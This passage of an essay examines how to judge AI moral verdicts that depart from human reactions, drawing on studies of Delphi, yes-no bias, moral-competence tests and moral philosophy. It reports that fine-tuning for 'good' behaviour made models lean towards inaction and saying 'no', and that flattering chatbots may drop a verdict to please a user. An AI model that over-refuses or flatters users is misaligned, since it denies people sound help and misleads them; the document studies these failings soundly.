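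### Better-informed sources

A model can also outperform its sources by relying on different people for different topics. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training models on the writing of simulated experts, who each knew only some of the facts about a fictional world of people and places. When the experts made random errors, a model trained on 100 of them, each knowing 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

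The researchers then gave the experts specialities. Each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, so most experts were wrong on any given topic. A model could still approach perfect accuracy if it learned from enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, because the well-informed minority then supplied most of the text on each topic.

This mechanism could explain why a system would side with a pained minority. People who have suffered bullying may write about mockery more often than others, so their views may carry extra weight in general text. They have no such advantage in reaction data, because each of the thirteen viewers supplies one set of answers about the clip, however little they know about bullying.

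A model may also combine facts that did not appear together in any single source. Suppose one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that founder was born. Abreu and colleagues asked models questions that required both kinds of fact. The models answered 34% correctly, and more than 60% when they could write out the intermediate step. A simple guessing strategy scored 20%.

In the mockery case, one source might mention that the man has a stammer, and another might explain that people who stammer find imitations of it humiliating. A system with both facts could understand the clip better than the amused viewers did. The moderator can test this by giving the facts to new viewers and withholding them from the system. If better information caused the departure, the new viewers' reactions should move towards the system's verdict, and the system's verdict towards the original viewers'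 reactions. Abreu and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results make this explanation plausible for moral verdicts but don't show that it is ever correct for them.

### Extension to new cases

A system sometimes has to judge a situation unlike any in its training data, and its verdict may then depart from human reactions that nobody recorded. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 259 situations, which they wrote by adding context to simple actions, such as mowing the lawn late at night and mowing it late at night in the middle of nowhere. When added context changed people's judgements, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, but they agreed with people's 74.5% of the time when the researchers also counted the size of the change.

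On stranger questions, Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers report, for example, that it approved of "performing genocide if it creates jobs". People recognise at once that the jobs do not outweigh the genocide. Delphi had learned from many everyday examples in which a good purpose makes an action more acceptable, and it may have wrongly applied this pattern to genocide.

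Jiang and colleagues also gave Delphi about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups. They counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3% of the statements overall, but on about 6% of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is, when the researchers meant them as claims about how it should be.

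Talat and colleagues found similar confusion in Delphi's ordinary answers. For drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, Delphi gave "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral verdict. It gave "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. If the moderator's system labels the mockery "bad", she should find out whether that means morally wrong, ill-mannered or unpleasant to watch. Some apparent departures from human reactions will disappear once she knows.

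When the system's verdict does mean "wrong", she can test how it extends its judgements by showing it a series of clips that differ in one respect at a time. The man might look hurt, then neutral, then delighted. If the system has extended a sensible pattern, its verdict should soften along the series but stay the same when only the colour of his shirt changes. Erratic changes would suggest that the system can't judge such cases reliably.

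### Superficial cues

Sometimes the question causes the departure, rather than the clip. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Would you leave the call to help? Would you stay on the call rather than help? Language models often answered "no" to both questions, which is a contradiction.

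The example illustrates a finding in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The study first compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, and the models chose more altruistically than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. People tend to prefer doing nothing in such cases, and the models showed this tendency more strongly.

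In a second study, with 474 participants, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not share this bias. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Such biases could easily produce contradictory advice about the mockery. A system that leans towards "no" might answer "no" to "Is this clip acceptable?" and "no" to "Should I take it down?" The first answer seems to depart from the amused majority and the second seems to agree with it, but the system may have no settled view.

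In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

Newer models have similar problems in more varied forms. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas. The method compares two versions of a question with opposite meanings. Applied to the mockery, let p₊ be the probability that the system condemns the friends when "yes" means "wrong", and p₋ the probability that it condemns them when "no" means "wrong". Two simple formulas then separate the system's view from the effect of the answer format:

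view = p₊ + p₋ − 1

format effect = p₊ − p₋

If the system condemns the friends 90% of the time in one version and 80% in the other, its view is 0.7 and the format effect is 0.1. If the figures are 90% and 10%, its view is 0 and the format effect is 0.8. Such a system answers "yes" to almost anything, and a moderator who asked only the first version would mistake the 90% condemnation rate for a firm moral verdict.

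Huang found some effect of this kind in every model. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a format effect of −0.91, close to the largest possible. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the order of the options accounted for the rest. Reasoning removed most of the effect in this model but did not help consistently in others. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels revealed a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed.

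These effects were largest when a model was nearly undecided and almost vanished when it clearly favored one verdict, so they are most likely to mislead a moderator on clips that divide people. A simple remedy is to let the system state its verdict in its own words. In Huang's study, two other models classified these free-text answers, agreed on 99.3% of them and never assigned opposite verdicts. The classified verdicts were also largely consistent with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas.

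The moderator should keep reworded questions sensible. Dillion and colleagues criticise an earlier test that included the sentence "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People find such sentences confusing too, so a strange answer to one is poor evidence that a model judges by superficial cues.

### Missed features

A system can also go wrong by overlooking what matters in a scene. Most tests of moral judgement cannot detect this, because the test writers have already picked out the relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this problem with six models from 2024 and 2025.

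In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 short moral scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each task. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

 

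For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new scenarios, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well. On the remaining tasks, the models mostly did at least as well as ordinary people. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the tasks.

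The drop was moderate. The largest difference, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that people would prefer its list of relevant features to the human one about 41% of the time. In the first experiment, the best model's list would have won about 58% of the time. The human responses were also the best of several for each scenario, which made them harder to beat, and differences in writing style may have affected the comparisons. Newer models may do better, but the experiment is still a reason for a moderator to distrust a good score on tidy examples.

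A video is much closer to the second kind of scenario. The important detail in the mockery clip might be a two-second shot of the man laughing and handing his friends the script. A system that missed it could condemn a harmless joke. The moderator can check for this by telling the system outright that "the man wrote these jokes himself". If the verdict changes, the system can take the detail into account when it is stated, but had failed to detect it or its importance in the video. If the verdict stays the same, she should look for another cause.

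### Later training

Developers usually train a system in stages, and a later stage can override what the system learned from people's reactions. Cheung and colleagues found evidence of this in a fourth study, which compared versions of the same model. Dolan reports that the version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot was biased towards inaction and towards answering "no". The version trained only to predict text did not show these biases, and neither did a third version, trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore seem to have come from training the model to behave well, at least in this family of models.

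*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that updates did not always bring a model closer to people's choices.

Later training can also correct a bias. Jiang and colleagues collected questions that Delphi had got wrong in a public demonstration, many of them about social justice, and paid people to judge them. After the researchers retrained Delphi on these judgements, its failure rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Crowdworkers still made the new judgements, but the researchers had chosen the topics.

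Delphi's developers also built a version with explicit rules. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each part, and adds judgements based on ten moral principles such as "do not kill". It then searches for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", Delphi's favourable judgement of "achieve a greater good" conflicts with the rule against killing. Anyone can inspect the list of judgements and see which one the system rejected. Most later training leaves no such list, so the best evidence is usually a comparison of the system's verdicts before and after that training.

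### Diagnosing the verdict on the mockery

Before looking for the source of the verdict, the moderator should ask for it in free text and in both the positive and the negative form. If the verdict stays the same, its main possible sources are the three pained viewers, general text, and a rule that the developers added later.

Since a record of pain contains no moral claim, something else must have linked the viewers' pain to wrongness, either a rule added later or moral views the system learned from text. The developers can find out which by retraining a copy of the system without any reports of pain and, separately, switching off the rule while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

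| | Still "wrong" without the rule | No longer "wrong" without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Still "wrong" without the pain reports** | General text was probably enough | A rule that ignores reactions, such as "flag all ridicule" |
| **No longer "wrong" without the pain reports** | Reports of pain, combined with moral views from text | A rule about pain, such as condemning an act if a fifth of viewers feel it |

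The developers should remove reports of pain from all the clips, because deleting only the three viewers' responses would probably change little. The system could have learned to predict pain from thousands of similar scenes. If the verdict disappears only when they delete those three responses, the system has probably memorised this clip, and the moderator could infer little about other clips from its verdict.

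The top left cell of the table requires some caution, because general text and a rule might each be enough to produce the verdict. Removing only one would then leave the verdict unchanged, so the developers would have to remove both to find out whether they were producing it.

A moderator who cannot retrain anything can still learn a lot by testing the system on other clips. She could show it a clip of a dentist at work that makes about a quarter of viewers wince for the patient. A system that applied the one-fifth rule would condemn the dentist, but one that relied on what people write about dentists would not. She could then show it a clip of friends spreading a cruel rumour about a man who never finds out, filmed so blandly that viewers feel almost nothing. A system that applied the one-fifth rule would not condemn the friends, but one that had learned about betrayal from novels and advice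 columns probably would.

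## Deciding what a departing verdict is worth

Suppose the moderator has traced the system's verdict on the mockery to general text, and has confirmed that the system registered what happened in the clip and that "wrong" means morally wrong. She laughed at the clip herself and thinks the friends did nothing bad. She still has to decide whether the verdict should change her mind. The system's developers might offer a single figure in its favour, the rate at which its verdicts match people's.

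### Why agreement rates cannot settle the matter

Delphi's verdicts, for example, differed from the crowdworkers' labels 7.2% of the time, as Jiang and colleagues found. Suppose that every item has a right answer, that there are only two possible verdicts, and that the labels are right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 items, 900 labels are right, and the system disagrees with 72 labels. In each disagreement, either the label or the system is right. The system's accuracy is therefore:

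A = h − d + 2x

Here h is the accuracy of the labels, d is the rate of disagreement, and x is the share of all items on which the system disagrees and is right. The system's accuracy is 82.8% if the labels are right in all 72 disagreements (x = 0), and 97.2% if the system is right in all 72. The agreement rate is 92.8% in both cases.

A system that agreed with every label would be right 90% of the time, so closer agreement can make a good system worse. Verdicts that match the labels can also be wrong. The labels contain 100 mistakes and the system departs from only 72 labels, so it must repeat at least 28 of the mistakes.

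For difficult cases, 90% may be too generous. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a check in which three annotators chose the better action in 100 everyday dilemmas. Each pair agreed on only 65% to 68% of them. When two people give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, so the three could have been right at most 83% of the time on average. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person in the dilemma. People might similarly agree that the man in the clip was hurt but disagree about whether his friends wronged him.

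An overall rate also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched people well when most people agreed, but failed to reflect the range of views when people were divided. A system can therefore score well on easy cases and still be a poor guide to clips like this one.

Combining people's answers into one label causes a further problem, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, discuss. Different ways of combining judgements give different results, and the combined judgements can contradict one another. Suppose three annotators all think the mockery is wrong if and only if the man was hurt and had not agreed to the joke:

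| | Was he hurt? | Had he agreed? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annotator C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent. A system that accepted the majority's answers to the first two questions, and correctly applied the principle that all three annotators share, would depart from the majority label and conclude that the mockery is wrong.

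### What value is decides what counts as an error

The calculations so far require moral questions to have right answers, but they leave open what makes an answer right. On the simplest response-dependent view, value is whatever people actually respond to. If people in general are amused by the mockery and do not object to it, it isn't wrong, and a system that condemns it has made an error. Thirteen viewers may not represent people in general, so a departure from their reactions could still be correct. This view makes departures easy to score, but it implies that a society whose members are indignant at gay couples cannot be mistaken about them.

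David Hume and Adam Smith looked for a better standard than the average response. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume appealed to the joint verdict of critics with long practice, fine discernment and no prejudice. He was writing about beauty, but Smith applied a similar idea to conduct in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith's impartial spectator imagines being in the affected person's position. On Smith's account, the moderator should ask whether such a spectator would share any resentment the man feels towards his friends.

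In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth gave a fuller definition of an ideal observer. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interest in the case, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. An act is wrong if this observer would disapprove of it. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular.

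On this view, a verdict that departs from human reactions may correct them. If the friends mock the man every day and the amused viewers did not know this, a verdict that took it into account could be closer to the ideal observer's response than theirs was. But the observer's authority comes from how it would react, and a system without feelings can only predict reactions. Such a system is therefore not itself an ideal observer, although it has read a great deal and knows no one in the clip. Its lack of personal interest does not make it impartial either, because it may have absorbed its sources' prejudices.

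The definition may not always yield a single answer. Two people could know everything about the mockery and have no stake in it, yet one might find it funny and the other cruel. Firth's condition that the observer be "normal" does not obviously rule out either of them.

If value is independent of anyone's responses, even fully informed and impartial people could be wrong, and a departing verdict could be a discovery. But departing is not itself evidence that the system is right. If 18 of its 72 departing verdicts are right, each one has a 25% chance of being right until the moderator learns more about it.

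Expressivists such as the philosopher Simon Blackburn think that someone who calls the mockery wrong is expressing an attitude towards it rather than describing a fact. A system with no attitudes could at most pass on other people's. Expressivists can still make sense of moral error. On Blackburn's account, someone who worries that their moral view is mistaken is roughly worrying that they would give it up if they were better informed or less biased. The moderator could therefore treat the verdict as a reason to re-examine her attitude. She would call it a correction only if she came to disapprove of the mockery herself.

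She can assess most departures without choosing between these theories. If the system has mistaken the friends for strangers harassing the man, none of the theories supports its verdict. If it has noticed a threat that the viewers missed, she has a reason to reconsider on every theory except the simplest response-dependent view. The choice of theory matters most when people know all the relevant facts, have no stake in the case and still disagree with the system. An ideal observer theorist would then have to call the system's verdict an error, while a realist could regard it as a possible discovery.

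### How thermometers came to overrule touch

The history of measuring temperature offers a hopeful precedent for such discoveries. People first judged heat by touch, and they had reason to trust early thermometers partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter. Later, people came to trust thermometers over touch when the two disagreed. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives one reading. Perhaps a system trained on human feelings could likewise come to correct them.

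The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Scientists could not check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without already having an accurate thermometer. They started with standards that were roughly right and used the results to improve them. Touch was good enough to establish that boiling water is hotter than ice. Scientists then used freezing and boiling as fixed points for their scales, but found that the boiling point varied with air pressure and the material of the vessel, so they had to control these conditions before they could rely on it.

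Thermometers calibrated to the same fixed points still gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, and he didn't have to assume any theory of heat to choose them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular substance.

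Clear moral cases, such as torturing someone for fun, can serve as fixed points. Many people once thought slavery was clearly permissible, so these fixed points may need revision, as the boiling point did. Checking AI systems for agreement resembles Regnault's comparisons, but his thermometers did not learn from each other's readings, whereas language models learn from overlapping collections of text.

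People can also explain some moral errors, much as they can explain why lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. If the viewers watched the clip in a room full of laughing people, their amusement may have come more from the laughter around them than from the joke. The moderator could discount their amusement for that reason without first assuming that the mockery was wrong.

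Physical theory is much harder to match. Temperature helps predict when ice will melt and how much a gas will expand, and people can observe both without relying on how hot things feel. The researchers could use collisions to check the simulated car in a similar way, but there is no agreed equivalent for wrongness. The nearest is reflective equilibrium. As Jiang and colleagues explain, Rawls later revised his 1951 proposal so that general principles of justice could correct people's judgements of particular cases, and those judgements could also correct the principles. People can use this method to overrule a reaction, but those who start from different judgements may end up with different principles, and they would have no experiment to decide between them.

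The history of thermometers therefore shows that something calibrated against human feelings can later correct them, which answers one objection to the system. But further checks were needed before thermometers could be trusted over feelings, and the same would be true of a moral system.

### Judging the reasons

A moderator can assess the system's reasons without trusting its verdict, because a good reason is just as good when it comes from an unreliable source. If the system's output includes "he asks them to stop and they carry on", she can replay the clip to check whether this is true, and decide for herself whether it matters.

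Researchers have paid more attention to models' verdicts than to their reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that test the moral abilities of language models. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 75% compared these with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 39% assessed the quality of the models' reasoning. None tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict.

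Snoswell and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions, so they recommend judging a system as we judge one another. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. By this standard, "harmless fun" and "wrong" could both be acceptable verdicts on the mockery, and a departure from one to the other need not be an error. But someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and in a homophobic society, most people might exclude the view that a gay couple may hold hands in public.

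A stated reason that did not produce the verdict can still be true and important, so the moderator may use it to judge this clip. But it would help her little in predicting how the system will judge the next one. If the system mentions the man's request to stop but actually condemns all ridicule, it will also condemn friends who ridicule each other but stop when asked.

Evidence about the quality of models' reasons is mixed. The MoReBench test scores models' written analyses of moral dilemmas against criteria compiled by philosophers. In *MoReBench* (2026), Handoko, Siegel and Lee report that models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those about reasoning logically. In a paper of the same name, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report that models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they reasoned about morality. A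 moderator should therefore not assume that a system good at mathematics is also good at ethics.

Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that the test underrates the models. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, whereas the models had written ordinary answers, which naturally leave things out. When Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models included 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. When 11 models wrote lists for 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

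These results show that models can name many relevant considerations, but perhaps not that they can weigh them. Four small models scored 81% to 86% at listing considerations, almost as well as the leading models, but their ordinary answers scored only 53% to 58%. A long list of standard considerations may be fairly easy to produce. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing what matters from organising it into a sound argument.

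The moderator can still use this ability. Before asking for a verdict, she could ask the system for everything that might matter about the mockery, then check each item that could change her mind. She should also ask for the best case that the friends did nothing wrong, because a fluent system can produce plausible reasons for either side, and hearing only one would make its verdict look better supported than it is.

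### Telling reasoning from imitation

A model can also produce a good reason because similar reasons are common in its training text. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their "facsimile problem" as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

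Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Training data already includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so testers need unfamiliar puzzles. Testers should also change some details that matter morally and others that do not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

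People write about mockery so often that a system could condemn it by imitation alone. The moderator might therefore try a stranger case, in which the man fears hecklers and pays his friends to insult him before his first stand-up performance. The system's verdict should change if the friends keep going after the agreed time and he is in tears, but not if they rehearse in a kitchen instead of a garage.

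*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) develops this kind of test on a larger scale, checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when a story changes in ways that should not matter. Testers do not have to decide whether each answer is right, and they avoid using one model of uncertain moral ability to grade another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by the structure of a model's judgements, without treating human answers as the standard.

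A system can pass these checks while being consistently wrong, for example by condemning every gay couple whatever the day or place. Deciding which details should not matter can also require a moral judgement. People disagree, for instance, about whether it matters if the person being mocked is a friend or a stranger. Failing a check is therefore more informative than passing one. If the verdict changes when the rehearsal moves to a garage, something other than the morality of the case is affecting it, but a stable verdict could still rest on a bad principle.

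### Agreement among systems

The moderator could also ask other systems about the clip. Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time, whichever verdict is correct, and all three condemn the mockery. If their errors are independent, someone who started with no view would now have odds of 64 to 1 that the mockery is wrong. But suppose the three judge independently in only half of all cases. In the other half, they repeat a common source that is also right 80% of the time. The odds then fall to about 6 to 1, little better than the 4 to 1 from a single system.

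Systems from different companies probably have a lot in common. Chiu and colleagues found that models favour certain moral theories, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics, and suggest that popular training methods may be responsible. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do. Models can also share human biases. *A moral Turing test* describes how two older GPT models, like people, more readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several when the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when it was personal, such as pushing someone in front of it.

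Agreement between the systems would be stronger evidence if they had learned from sources with different prejudices. A developer might compare systems trained on text in different languages, or from communities with different attitudes to teasing. Even then, the systems could agree and be wrong, because many societies have shared moral errors such as accepting slavery. Disagreement is useful too, because it can lead the moderator to a fact that only one system detected.

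### Later endorsement and the problem of persuasion

If a departure is a real correction, people who think about it carefully should often come to accept it. This check is appealing because most theories of value give some weight to reflection. But people may accept a verdict because a system persuaded them, whether or not the verdict is right.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigated whether people weigh an AI system's reasons or simply defer to it. In the first study, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning it could sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than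 those who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher instead of ChatGPT made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 participants first chatted with a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to give some of them useless advice. When one person asked about lazy teammates, it suggested holding daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated this version as much less trustworthy than the useful one, but its later advice about a dilemma changed their answers about as much.

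To test whether these results came from people judging the reasons on their merits, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. They conclude that people tend to defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong.

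This conclusion is limited because the third study used only selfish advice, and its "good" reasons, such as having an extra $100 to spend, may already have been obvious to participants. A reason that reveals something new might persuade people more. The researchers also had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs confirming. Still, a moderator cannot assume that people who come to accept a system's verdict do so because its reasons are good.

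Chatbots can also persuade users that their own view is right. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier discusses research in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right. If the moderator tells such a system that she found the mockery funny, it may flatter her by withdrawing its verdict, and the withdrawal would not be evidence that the verdict was mistaken.

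A fairer test would give new viewers the facts and the best arguments on both sides, withhold the system's verdict, and ask for their views a week later. The developers could also have the system argue for "wrong" to one group and for "harmless" to another. If it won over 60% of each, its success would reflect its skill at persuasion. Systems that advise a billion people could also shape the opinions of later generations, so those generations' endorsement might not be an independent check, even though they can look back without the old prejudices.

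### How far the moderator should change her mind

Suppose the moderator begins 75% confident that the mockery is harmless, leaving a 25% chance that it is wrong, or odds of 1 to 3. The rates below are invented and the calculation treats the three results as independent, but it shows roughly how much each result could shift those odds.

| Result | How often it occurs if the verdict is right | How often it occurs if the verdict is mistaken | Chance that the mockery is wrong afterwards |
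|---|---|---|---|
| The system judges similar clips consistently | 80% | 60% | 31% |
| A second system agrees | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Most new viewers condemn the mockery after hearing both sides | 70% | 50% | 48% |

She was fairly sure at first that the system was mistaken, but after all three results she should be almost evenly divided. No single result should change her view much, because mistaken verdicts often pass the same checks. A failed check could change it more. For example, if the system had judged similar clips inconsistently, the chance that the mockery is wrong would have fallen from 25% to about 14%.

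The system's reasons could change her mind completely or not at all. Suppose its reason is that the man asks his friends to stop and they continue. She replays the clip and sees that this is true, and she already believes that people should stop teasing someone who asks them to. She should now accept that the mockery was wrong, even if the system failed every other check, because her conclusion no longer depends on trusting the system.

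If the only reason is that people are laughing at him, she has learned nothing new, because she knew that when she formed her opinion. She should then change her view only as far as the other checks justify.

The hardest case is a reason that rests on facts she accepts and a principle she doesn't, such as "ridicule is disrespectful even when everyone enjoys it". She can test the principle on cases she feels surer about, such as a wedding speech that affectionately pokes fun at the groom. If the principle implies that the speech is wrong, but on reflection she can find nothing wrong with it, she has a good reason to reject the principle and keep her view of the clip. If she starts to notice guests laughing only because it would be awkward not to, she has a reason to look again at the man's face in the clip.
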